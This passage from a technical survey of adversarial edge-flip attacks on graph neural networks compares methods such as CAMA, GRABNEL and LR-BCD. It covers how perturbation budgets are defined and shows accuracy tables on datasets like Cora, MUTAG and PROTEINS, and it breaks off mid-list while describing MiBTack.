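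Peng and Xu credit part of the loss's strength to its gradients, which were more than ten times as large as GraD's for uncertain nodes. But the attacker flips the pair with the largest gradient, and multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing the relative weight of different nodes can change the ranking. With two classes, the new loss weights a node by GraD's factor times the gap between the teacher's margin and the student's. If the teacher gives a class 99% probability, the new loss weights the node nearly three times as much when the student gives that class 10% as when it gives it 90%, while GraD weights both cases equally.

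So the attack continues to target nodes after they are misclassified, but not once they are confidently wrong. The victim here trains its own weights, so a node that is only just wrong on the surrogate can easily be right on the victim, which may explain why the attack does not follow the advice to leave misclassified nodes alone. The confidence of the errors fits this account. Nodes misclassified under GraD mostly had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7 in the wrong class, while MetaDist's errors clustered near 1.

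Peng and Xu ran ten earlier attacks with a 5% budget, training each victim afresh on the altered graph. This table shows a GCN's accuracy after some of them:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 72.4% | 93.2% | 85.7% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 80.5% | 70.0% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Meta-Self | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
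| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

PGD with cross-entropy was the strongest attack on Cora in Xu and colleagues' test with fixed weights, but it did no harm there once the victim model was retrained. Ngo and colleagues had found that Nettack's flips did more damage after retraining. However, Nettack concentrates its flips on one target node, whose neighbourhood stays corrupted whatever the weights. Retraining can more easily undo flips that push many nodes slightly over the decision boundary.

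Most of MetaDist's advantage comes from the loss. With the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights lost nodes heavily as cross-entropy does, accuracy on Cora was 75.0%, about the same as with Meta-Self. With the reverse divergence and a fixed teacher, it was 68.4%, 1.1 points higher than with the full attack. The adapting teacher mattered more on the other three graphs, where it lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points.

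MetaDist was less effective when the victim model differed from the surrogate, which was a GCN. On Cora, it lowered a GCN's accuracy by 15.5 points but a graph attention network's by only 5.8, from 84.4% to 78.6%. GraD, an earlier attack, had lowered the graph attention network's accuracy to 79.7%.

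## Attacks on classifiers of whole graphs

When the victim model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, each test graph has its own budget of edge flips, and the attacker can't use flips left over from one graph on another. By contrast, an attacker who wants to lower a node classifier's overall accuracy on Cora has to spread one budget over all the test nodes. Most attacks on graph classifiers leave the victim's weights fixed.

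### The graphs

In MUTAG and NCI1, each graph is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. MUTAG's labels record whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria, and NCI1's record whether it slows the growth of lung cancer cells. In PROTEINS and D&D, each graph is a protein, labeled as an enzyme or a non-enzyme. The nodes in PROTEINS are structural elements such as helices, while those in D&D are amino acids. Each IMDB graph covers an actor and their co-stars, with edges between people who have appeared in a film together, and its label is a film genre. Each COLLAB graph covers a researcher and their collaborators, with edges between people who have worked together, and its label is the researcher's field.

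Most of the averages below come from *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022). The COLLAB row comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021), and the D&D row from *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024).

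| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Nodes per graph | Links per graph | Node pairs at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 152 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 2 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 431 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 2 | 39.1 | 72.8 | 743 |
| D&D | 1,178 | 2 | 284.3 | 715.7 | 40,277 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 2 | 19.8 | 96.5 | 186 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 3 | 13.0 | 65.9 | 78 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 3 | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | 2,738 |

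On graphs this small, exhaustive search is sometimes possible. An 18-node molecule has 153 possible flips, 11,628 sets of two and 585,276 sets of three, and an attacker who has the model could test all of them. Memory is not an obstacle either, since the dense adjacency matrix of an average D&D protein takes about a third of a megabyte. In an IMDB-MULTI graph of average size, 66 of the 78 node pairs are already linked, so most possible flips are deletions, whereas on Cora most are additions.

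### The gradient through the pooling step

When the target is a single node, a pair of nodes far away from it has a gradient of exactly zero. After pooling, the loss depends on the final vector $h_v$ of every node, and the link gradient adds up all their contributions:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{ij}}=\sum_{v}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_v}\cdot\frac{\partial h_v}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

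Both ends of any pair are in this sum, so any pair in the graph can matter.

The pooling rule determines the factor $\partial\mathcal L/\partial h_v$. Sum pooling passes the same gradient back to every node. Average pooling divides this gradient by the number of nodes $n$, which shrinks every pair's gradient equally and does not change their ranking. Max pooling sets each entry of the graph's vector to the largest value any node has for that entry, and only the node with that value receives a gradient for it.

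Max pooling adds another error to the gradient's estimate of a flip's effect. Suppose the two largest node values in some entry are 3.0 and 2.9. If a flip lowers the largest to 2.0, the gradient estimate for the pooled entry is a fall of 1.0, but the entry falls only to 2.9. Another flip might raise the second-largest value to 4.0, which would raise the pooled entry by 1.0, yet its gradient through this entry is zero.

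The greedy attack then works like FGA and stops when the graph's budget runs out. Papers on graph classification usually call this attack GradArgmax, the name of Dai and colleagues' version. Nettack and DICE are harder to adapt. Wan and colleagues point out that Nettack needs the victim's training data for its surrogate, which an attacker who sees only a test graph doesn't have, and that DICE needs node classes, which these datasets don't include.

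### CAMA: finding the influential nodes first

Wang and colleagues plotted GradArgmax's flips on a MUTAG molecule and found them bunched around one node. They took this as a sign that the gradient captures only local information, and their attack, CAMA, chooses nodes before it chooses links. It borrows class activation mapping, a method for finding the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. If $w_c$ holds the final layer's weights for class $c$, the activation of node $v$ for that class is

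$$a_{vc}=\max(0,\;w_c\cdot h_v).$$

The classifiers use sum pooling, so the score of class $c$ is a constant plus the sum of $w_c\cdot h_v$ over all nodes. A node's activation is its term in this sum, with negative values set to zero.

CAMA ranks the nodes by activation for each class, and makes one further ranking from each node's best position in any class. Starting with the top node, it selects nodes in ranked order and flips the pairs between each new node and those already selected, until the budget runs out. It adds links only between nodes whose hidden vectors are not too similar, and deletes links only between nodes whose vectors are nearly the same. If the model still gives the right label, CAMA tries the next ranking. With two classes and a budget of two flips, it tests at most three altered molecules.

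A stronger version, CAMA-subgraph, searches only the pairs among the top half of the nodes, which leaves 36 of the 153 pairs in an 18-node molecule. It runs for up to 30 rounds, using flip variables like the ones in Xu and colleagues' relaxed attack. In each round it flips the highest-ranked pairs and stops if the label changes.

Wang and colleagues set the budget at 10% of each graph's links, rounded up. That is 2 flips in an average MUTAG molecule, 4 in NCI1 and 8 in PROTEINS. They compared a GCN with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the neighbours' vectors without dividing by degree. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker has the victim's weights.

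| Attack | MUTAG, GCN | MUTAG, GIN | PROTEINS, GCN | PROTEINS, GIN | NCI1, GCN | NCI1, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.0% | 89.9% | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 77.6% |
| Random flips | −4.8 | −16.4 | −1.0 | −4.1 | −9.5 | −11.0 |
| GradArgmax | −8.0 | −43.3 | −1.9 | −7.6 | −10.9 | −12.3 |
| CAMA | −11.1 | −47.1 | −3.2 | −9.4 | −20.7 | −22.4 |
| PR-BCD | −17.5 | −55.8 | −4.9 | −33.3 | −47.8 | −19.9 |
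| CAMA-subgraph | −25.4 | −74.4 | −6.9 | −33.4 | −61.4 | −54.4 |

Plain CAMA beats GradArgmax in every column, although it never computes a link gradient. PR-BCD does compute link gradients, and it usually beats plain CAMA. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against greedy gradient selection than against using gradients. CAMA-subgraph is also a gradient attack, and its advantage comes partly from searching a smaller area. On MUTAG it did best when it searched about 60% of the nodes. Restricting a perfect search can't improve its result, so the search over all pairs must have missed good flips. With only two flips per molecule, Wang and colleagues could have found the true optimum by trying every set of flips, but they didn't report doing so.

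GIN lost far more accuracy than the GCN on MUTAG and PROTEINS. A likely reason is that when an edge is added, GIN adds the new neighbour's whole vector to its sum, while the GCN's degree normalisation shrinks that vector, often to about a quarter of its size.

Wang and colleagues also attacked two less common models. IGNN finds its node vectors by solving an equation instead of stacking a fixed number of layers. Graph U-Net repeatedly drops the nodes with the lowest learned scores and later restores them. On NCI1, CAMA-subgraph lowered IGNN's accuracy by 49.7 points and Graph U-Net's by 23.8, while GradArgmax lowered them by 10.9 and 7.5. On PROTEINS, no attack lowered Graph U-Net's accuracy by more than 4 points. On IMDB-BINARY, ordinary projected gradient descent lowered GIN's accuracy more than CAMA-subgraph did, by 22.8 points compared with 21.5. CAMA-subgraph is also slow, taking 34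 seconds on MUTAG compared with 0.8 for CAMA and 0.3 for GradArgmax.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues generated flips on a GCN and applied them to the other models. CAMA-subgraph lowered GIN's accuracy by 59.5 points on MUTAG and 24.9 on PROTEINS, compared with 12.8 and 5.5 for GradArgmax. Their transfer figures for plain CAMA are hard to trust, because 11 of the 12 match the white-box figures to two decimal places. The transfer figures should come from the GCN's node rankings and the white-box figures from the victim's own, so they ought to differ.

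### GRABNEL: querying the victim

GRABNEL, the attack by Wan and colleagues, uses Bayesian optimisation instead of the victim model's gradients. The attacker submits altered graphs, sees the class probabilities, and tries to succeed with few queries. The attack fits a lightweight statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next query.

The attack loss is minus the classification margin, so a positive value means the attack succeeded. To predict the loss, GRABNEL relabels every node in each altered graph according to its own type and its neighbours' types, then counts how often each label occurs. A linear regression predicts the loss from these counts and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

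The attacker uses the budget one flip at a time. In each stage, a genetic search proposes graphs that differ from the current one by a single flip. The regression scores them, and the attacker sends the most promising to the victim. If none succeeds, the attacker keeps the flip that raised the loss most and begins the next stage. The attacker may undo earlier flips.

Wan and colleagues allowed up to $0.03n^2$ flips in a graph of $n$ nodes, and 40 queries per permitted flip. The 3% is a share of the squared number of nodes, not of the links. An average protein has 73 links, and the budget permits about 46 flips and 1,800 queries. For IMDB-MULTI, it permits 5 flips in a graph with 66 links. The table shows accuracy after each attack, including a white-box greedy gradient attack.

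| Attack | IMDB-MULTI, GCN | PROTEINS, GCN | COLLAB, GCN | IMDB-MULTI, GIN | PROTEINS, GIN | COLLAB, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% | 48.9% | 70.5% | 80.8% |
| Random search | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% | 40.4% | 23.2% | 73.0% |
| Genetic search | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% | 39.7% | 15.5% | 72.3% |
| Greedy gradient | 39.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% | 11.9% | 54.0% |
| GRABNEL | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% | 38.2% | 10.7% | 57.3% |

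The gradient attack did better than GRABNEL on IMDB-MULTI with both models and on COLLAB with GIN. GRABNEL did better in the other three cases, by one point in two of them and by 40 points for the GCN on PROTEINS, where the gradient attack was much worse than random search.

Wan and colleagues suggest that accurate gradients are hard to estimate for so many possible links, which is doubtful because a backward pass computes them exactly. They also suggest that the first-order estimate can be wrong for a whole flip. Their GCN used max pooling, which can also hide useful flips from the gradient. Their GIN used sum pooling and no degree normalisation, and the gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 11.9% on the same proteins.

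The GRABNEL paper reports no gradient attack on Graph U-Net. GRABNEL cut that model's accuracy on PROTEINS from 79.5% to 58.8%, while random search and genetic search each reduced it to 75.0%. On IMDB-MULTI, GRABNEL cut accuracy from 55.3% to 41.3%, and genetic search cut it to 44.0%.

Much of GRABNEL's strength comes from making one flip at a time and testing it. A version that does this with random candidates and no regression reduced the GCN's accuracy on PROTEINS to 10.1%, slightly lower than GRABNEL did. The regression helped when the budget was small or the graphs were large. With a budget of $0.003n^2$, about 5 flips in an average protein, the GCN's accuracy was 26.4% under GRABNEL and 32.1% under the random version. With $0.001n^2$, one or two flips, the figures were 52.6% and 60.5%. On COLLAB, with the full budget, they were 35.4% and 49.8%.

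### Why the pooling rule matters so much

Five edge flips lowered the accuracy of Wan and colleagues' GCN on PROTEINS by about 45 points, while in Wang and colleagues' tests, eight flips lowered a GCN's accuracy by at most 7 points. The attacks and models differ in several ways, but pooling probably explains much of the gap, because Wan and colleagues used max pooling and Wang and colleagues used sum pooling.

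In *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025) compared pooling rules on a two-layer GCN, averaging ten runs. The attacker could change up to 30% of each graph's links, which is about 10 flips in an average NCI1 molecule, 22 in PROTEINS, 29 in IMDB-BINARY and 215 in D&D. They call their gradient attack PGD, but they describe a greedy attack that picks the links with the largest gradients. Their random attack tries many random sets of flips and keeps the most damaging.

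| Dataset | Attack | Sum | Average | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | None | 74.2% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| | Random | 68.3% | 65.7% | 42.9% |
| | Gradient | 45.8% | 34.2% | 28.2% |
| NCI1 | None | 70.6% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| | Random | 26.1% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| | Gradient | 23.4% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| D&D | None | 75.1% | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| | Random | 61.9% | 64.4% | 19.7% |
| | Gradient | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
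| IMDB-BINARY | None | 52.9% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| | Random | 52.3% | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| | Gradient | 52.0% | 61.3% | 32.0% |

On PROTEINS, random flips lowered the GCN with sum pooling by 6 points and the one with max pooling by 30. The same table from Ennadir and colleagues compares the gradient attack with random search. With sum or average pooling, the gradient attack beat random search on all eight datasets. With max pooling, it did worse than random search on two, NCI1 and the protein dataset ENZYMES. It still beat random search on PROTEINS, so max pooling alone can't explain the gradient's failure in Wan and colleagues' test.

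Ennadir and colleagues also derived upper limits on how far the pooled vector can move when an attacker changes node features. The limit for sum pooling grows with the size and density of the graph, and the limit for average pooling is that limit divided by the number of nodes. In their measurements, sum-pooled vectors moved farthest, but sum pooling kept the highest accuracy of the three pooling methods under the gradient attack on PROTEINS. A sum over 39 nodes has a much larger norm than an average, so it can move farther without crossing the decision boundary.

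Their own rule, RS-Pool, represents the graph by the dominant direction of its node vectors, which accounts for the largest share of their combined size. A few corrupted nodes should have little effect on this direction if it is much stronger than the next one. On D&D, which has two classes, RS-Pool kept 30.4% accuracy under the gradient attack, compared with 16.6% for the next best of seven other rules and 50% expected from random guessing.

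Some published results for the same datasets could be mistaken for edge-flip results but come from attacks that change node features. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), reports that projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.2 lowers a GCN's accuracy from 73.4% to 56.7% on PROTEINS and from 75.7% to 54.9% on NCI1. A random attack lowers it to 66.7% and 67.1%, respectively. These results first appeared in work by Abbahaddou and colleagues on node-feature attacks. The budget of 0.2 limits changes to the features, and the random attack adds Gaussian noise scaled by 0.5 to them, so neither number is a share of edges.

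### Why the flips cluster

Wan and colleagues found that GRABNEL's flips often shared a node or lay close together, though the attack didn't require it. When they allowed new links only between nodes within two links of each other, GRABNEL did about as well. Bunching may therefore help make flips effective, although Wang and colleagues saw it as a defect of GradArgmax.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a reason. They consider a layer that simply adds up the features of each node's neighbours, and calculate the expected squared change in its output:

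$$\sum_{\{u,v\}}\big(K_{uu}+K_{vv}\big)+2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}}\sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'} .$$

Here $K_{vv'}$ is the expected product of the features of nodes $v$ and $v'$, and $\sigma$ is $+1$ for an added link and $-1$ for a deleted one. The first sum is over flips, and the second is over pairs of flips that share a node $u$. If every feature is 1, two additions with no node in common change four nodes by 1 each, so the squared changes sum to 4. Two additions that share a node change that node by 2 and two others by 1, so the squared changes sum to $4+1+1=6$.

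Their attack, Prob-PGD, looks for the flips that maximise this kind of expected change under the victim's own averaging rule. It uses the node features but no labels or trained weights. On MUTAG they trained ten two-layer GCNs with max pooling on 80% of the molecules and attacked the rest. Prob-PGD cut accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%, while the same number of random flips left it at 73.2%. Against a simplified GIN, Prob-PGD lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 76.6%, and random flips lowered it further, to 70.5%. Prob-PGD still moved the node vectors about three times as far, so a large change in the vectors does not always push a graph across the decision boundary.

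Zhang and colleagues describe the budget as 5% of edges, but their appendix defines it as $0.05n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. For an average MUTAG molecule, which has 20 edges, this formula allows about 16 flips, whereas 5% of the edges would be a single flip.

They also report that beyond 3%, or about 10 flips, the GCN does no better than always guessing the majority class. About two-thirds of MUTAG's compounds belong to one class, so that strategy scores around 66%. The GCN scored only 70% before the attack, so the drop to 66% is small, but at the full budget it scores 42.9%, far below the majority-class level.

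## How a perturbation budget is defined and compared

Two papers can both report a 5% budget and allow very different numbers of flips. For example, the two definitions of Prob-PGD's budget give flip counts that differ by a factor of 16 on a MUTAG molecule. Comparing attacks requires converting each budget into a number of flips and checking how many nodes those flips have to cover.

### Budgets for a single target

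The simplest budget allows the same number of edge flips for every target. Ngo and colleagues allowed one flip per target, and their formula sums the changes over pairs with $u<v$ so that each undirected link counts once. One flip can double the number of links at a node that has only one, but it changes the number by only 1% at a node that has a hundred.

Zügner and colleagues set Nettack's budget to $\Delta=d_t+2$, where $d_t$ is the target's degree. An attacker who only adds links can therefore always give the target more new neighbours than it already had. The two extra flips matter most at low degrees, and they triple the budget for a target with one neighbour.

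A third rule sets the budget to a fraction of the target's degree, $\Delta=\varepsilon d_t$. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler and colleagues) uses it for single-target attacks, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.25 and 1. *GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses $\varepsilon=1$ for the random baseline DICE, which deletes $b$ of the target's $M$ links and adds $M-b$ links to nodes of other classes.

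The table gives the flips each rule allows, rounded down to whole flips:

| Target's degree | Fixed count of 1 | Degree plus two | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 27 | 1 | 29 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| 100 | 1 | 102 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

At a typical Cora node, with four links, the budget ranges from one flip to six. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the attacker can't flip any edges at a node with fewer than four links.

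### One budget for many targets

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy usually gets a budget of $\Delta=\varepsilon m$ flips, a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the graph's $m$ edges. Zügner and Günnemann used this budget for Metattack, and Geisler and colleagues used it for their global attacks. On Cora, 5% of the 5,429 edges is 271 flips, or about 0.007% of the 3.67 million node pairs. Some researchers keep only the largest connected component, which has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so their 5% budget is 253 flips.

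The same percentage also allows far more flips per node on a dense graph. On Squirrel, 5% of 217,073 links is about 10,850 flips, or about two per node, while Cora's 271 flips are about one per ten nodes.

Budgets are also hard to compare because one flip changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so a limit on changed entries allows half as many flips as the same limit on changed links. Zügner and Günnemann write their constraint as at most $\Delta$ changed entries, then explain that they allow $2\Delta$ because the matrix is symmetric. Akhondzadeh and colleagues write EvA's constraint as a sum over every entry of the flip matrix, which would count each flip twice. However, their search stores each candidate as a list of node pairs and counts each pair once.

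Ambiguity about whether to count each link once or twice can double a reported budget. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) equate a 5% budget on Cora-ML with 798 changed edges. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so 5% is 399 flips, and counting every link twice gives 798. They argue that such budgets are too generous because 798 is more than 100 times the average degree of 5.68. With 399 flips the multiple is 70, which still supports their argument.

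When the attacker is after only some of the nodes, a budget based on the whole graph gives each of them a larger share. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore take a fraction of the links that touch the attacked nodes. Gosch and colleagues use

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon\sum_{u\in\mathcal A} d_u/2\Big\rfloor,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of attacked nodes and the brackets mean rounding down. If the attacker is after every node, the sum of degrees counts each link twice, the division by two corrects for this, and the result is again a fraction of all links. If the attacked nodes are a small part of the graph, most of their links lead to nodes outside the set, so the sum counts those links only once and the formula still halves them.

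Suppose the attacker is after a random 10% of Cora's nodes. Those 271 nodes have about 1,087 link ends between them. Around 54 links should join two of the attacked nodes, which leaves about 1,032 links that touch at least one. A 5% budget then means:

| 5% of | Flips | Flips per attacked node |
|---|---|---|
| all links in the graph | 271 | 1.00 |
| links touching the attacked nodes | about 51 | 0.19 |
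| half the attacked nodes' summed degrees | 27 | 0.10 |

These rules give budgets that differ by a factor of ten for the same graph, targets and percentage. Erdogan and colleagues, whose test set was this size, used the rule that gives the largest budget.

### Budgets that grow with the square of the graph's size

GRABNEL's budget is $0.03n^2$ flips in a graph of $n$ nodes. Wan and colleagues credit the 3% ratio to *GraphAttacker*. Because $n^2$ counts every pair of nodes twice, this budget is about 6% of the possible links.

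The number of links in a sparse graph grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so a budget proportional to $n^2$ becomes looser relative to the number of links as graphs get larger. The table shows the 3% rule applied to graphs of average size from several datasets, and to Cora. In REDDIT-MULTI-5K, each graph is an online discussion whose participants are linked by their replies.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | $0.03n^2$ | As a share of the links |
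|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-MULTI | 13.0 | 65.9 | 5.1 | 8% |
| MUTAG | 17.9 | 19.8 | 9.6 | 49% |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 72.8 | 45.9 | 63% |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | 166.5 | 7% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 508.8 | 594.9 | 7,766 | 1,305% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 219,998 | 4,052% |

Under this rule, an 18-node molecule with about 20 links gets 9 flips, enough to delete nearly half of them. IMDB-MULTI and COLLAB graphs are so dense that the rule allows changes to less than a tenth of their links. On Cora, a node-classification graph, it would allow 40 times as many flips as there are links. Wan and colleagues didn't apply the rule to any node-classification graph, but they did use it on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, where it permits 13 times as many flips as an average graph has links. Their limit of 20,000 queries per graph is more restrictive there, leaving fewer than three queries per permitted flip, compared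 with 40 on the smaller graphs.

Rounding also matters on graphs this small. A 5% budget on a molecule with 19 links is 0.95 of a flip, so an attacker who rounds down can't change that molecule but can make one flip in a molecule with 20 links. CAMA's budget is 10% of the links, rounded up, so a molecule with 11 links gets two flips, or 18%. Depending on the rounding rule, an average accuracy over a set of molecules can therefore include some that the attacker could not change, or some where it could flip almost twice the stated share of links.

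### Budgets met only on average

Xu and colleagues' relaxed attack limits only the expected number of flips during the search, so the number in a random draw varies. If a budget of 271 flips is spread over 542 node pairs, each with a flip probability of one half, the standard deviation is about 12 flips, or 4% of the budget.

The attacker discards any draw that exceeds the budget, so the final set of flips still stays within it. In *GraphAttacker*, a neural network instead produces an altered neighbourhood all at once. The attacker then checks whether the changes fit the budget and, if they don't, trains the network further and tries again.

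### Where a global budget gets spent

A budget for the whole graph limits the total number of flips but not where the attacker puts them. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, examined where Metattack puts its flips on Cora. For a given part of the graph, they divided the number of flips there by the number of links originally there. This local rate can exceed 100% because added links count as flips.

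At a global rate of 20%, the local rate among links joining two training nodes was already above 100%. Among links with one end in the training set, the local rate passed 100% at a global rate of 25%. If the training nodes are a random tenth of the graph, about 50 of the 5,069 links join two training nodes, and about 912 (18%) have exactly one end in the training set. A global rate of 25% is 1,267 flips, so more than 70% of the flips went to the group with 18% of the links.

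Concentrating flips in and around the training set makes the attack stronger. Zhan and Pei tested this by comparing two versions of DICE, one that flipped edges anywhere in the graph and one that placed 10% of its flips inside the training set and the rest along its border. The two versions did similar damage at low budgets, but at a budget of 50% the concentrated version's misclassification rate was 56% higher.

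It also makes the attack depend on which nodes the owner trains on. Zhan and Pei altered Cora with Metattack, then swapped the training and validation sets, each 10% of the nodes, before training a GCN:

| Global rate | Trained on the expected nodes | Trained on the validation nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |

Swapping the sets removed nearly all the damage, so the accuracy of 55.9% at a 20% budget applies to an attacker who knows exactly which labelled nodes the graph's owner will use. Zhan and Pei's own attack tries to avoid this dependence by training its surrogates on several different parts of the graph, with labels from a clustering algorithm. It then favours flips whose gradients agree across the surrogates.

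### Limits on each node

A local budget limits how many edge flips can touch any one node, and an attack can have both a global and a local budget. Gosch and colleagues introduced LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD with both limits, after finding that PR-BCD gave many successfully attacked Cora-ML nodes more flips than they had edges. This happened at global budgets of both 10% and 25%. They set the local budget to half the node's degree, rounded down, except on ogbn-arxiv, where they used a quarter.

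Each flip has to fit the local budgets of both nodes it touches, whether or not the attacker is targeting them. A node with one link has a local budget of zero, so the attacker can't change its links, though flips at its neighbour can still change its prediction. According to Gosch and colleagues, most Cora-ML nodes have fewer than three links, so most have a local budget of zero or one.

PR-BCD meets a global budget by subtracting the same amount from every flip's value, but this doesn't limit the number of flips at any particular node. LR-BCD sorts the flips by value and goes down the list, accepting each one that fits within the global budget and the local budgets of both its nodes. Suppose the global budget is two flips, each node's local budget is one, and the best flips are $t$–$a$ with a value of 0.9, $t$–$b$ with 0.8 and $c$–$d$ with 0.5. In the final selection of whole flips, LR-BCD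 accepts $t$–$a$, rejects $t$–$b$ because $t$ has used up its budget, and accepts $c$–$d$. This greedy selection may miss the best combination, but it takes little more time than sorting the list, and the result always satisfies the global and local budgets.

The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary GCN under each attack. Gosch and colleagues left the test nodes out of the training graph and kept the trained weights fixed.

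| Dataset | No attack | 10%, global limit only | 10%, with local limits | 25%, global limit only | 25%, with local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 59.1% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 12.1% | 20.1% | 6.9% | 15.8% |

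On the two Cora graphs, the local limits raised accuracy under attack by less than two points at a 10% budget, so the attack mostly found other flips that did nearly as much damage. At 25%, the limits kept accuracy 4 to 14 points higher. With a budget that large, an attacker without local limits can do extra damage by rewiring whole neighbourhoods.

The choice of limit also affects defences. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand an attack by training it on graphs that the attack keeps altering. Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained GPRGNN, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. On a small social network, it learned to almost ignore the links when the attacker had no local limits, but it still used them when local limits applied.

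On Citeseer, the model trained against a given type of attack was the most accurate under that attack. Under a 25% budget with local limits, GPRGNN kept 70.1% accuracy after training against LR-BCD and 68.5% after training against PR-BCD. When the attacker had only a global limit, the accuracies were 60.9% and 64.3%, respectively.

Researchers also describe local limits differently. Gosch and colleagues count every flip at a node, whether it adds or removes a link. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe the same constraint as a limit on how much a node's degree may grow. For a node with four links and a limit of half its degree, the first rule allows two flips. The second, read literally, would let an attacker delete all four links and add six, because the node's degree would rise by only two.

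### Success as a curve over the budget

An attack's success rate at one budget gives little information about how it performs at others. Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes of Cora-ML with PR-BCD and with SGA, Li and colleagues' large-graph attack, which takes its gradients from a linear surrogate. They targeted a GCN and set the budget as a fraction of the target node's degree. The table shows the share of targets misclassified, with margins of error of up to 5 points.

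| Budget ÷ degree | PR-BCD, weights fixed | SGA, weights fixed | PR-BCD, after retraining | SGA, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 36% | 46% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 51% | 79% | 64% |
| 1 | 96% | 82% | 97% | 95% |

With fixed weights, the two attacks look equally strong when the budget is a quarter of the target's degree, but PR-BCD leads by 14 points at the larger budgets. After retraining, the gap is 15 points at half the degree but almost disappears at the full degree, where both attacks succeed on nearly every target. A comparison at a single budget could therefore show a tie or a large gap, depending on the budget chosen.

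The useful range of budgets also depends on the graph. On ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD caused 92% of its target nodes to be misclassified with a budget of a quarter of each node's degree, and all of them with a budget of half, so those budgets are too large to show differences between strong attacks.

The points on each curve describe different sets of nodes, because Geisler and colleagues chose targets separately for each budget and kept only nodes whose budget came to at least one flip. A budget of a quarter of the degree therefore excludes every node with fewer than four links, while a budget of the full degree excludes only nodes with no links. Some of the rise from 38% to 96% could come from adding low-degree nodes, where a single flip changes much of the neighbourhood.

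A failed attack doesn't prove that a node is safe at that budget, because a better search might succeed. A certificate guarantees that no set of flips within a stated limit can change the prediction. Gosch and colleagues used a method that classifies each node by majority vote over 100,000 randomly altered copies of the graph. In each copy, every existing link had a 60% chance of disappearing and every missing link a 1% chance of appearing. The resulting guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

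These certificates have separate limits for edge additions and deletions. When Gosch and colleagues used an ordinary GCN to classify the Citeseer copies, the majority vote was correct and certified for 1.7% of nodes against any three additions and for 4.8% against any five deletions. With GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD, the figures were 69.1% and 69.8%. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the underlying model's single prediction on the graph, so it gives little information about how far PR-BCD's attacks on an ordinary GCN are from the best possible ones.

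### Searching for the smallest budget that works

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed budget with a search for the fewest flips that change each target's label. They call that number the node's robustness, $\rho_v$. If the attacker could find $\rho_v$ exactly for every target, the success rate at any budget would be the share of targets with $\rho_v\le\Delta$, or with $\rho_v\le\varepsilon d_v$ for a degree-based budget.

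Their attack, MiBTack, changes only the target's own links and adjusts the budget as it goes. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the values of the possible flips, using a loss based on the classification margin.
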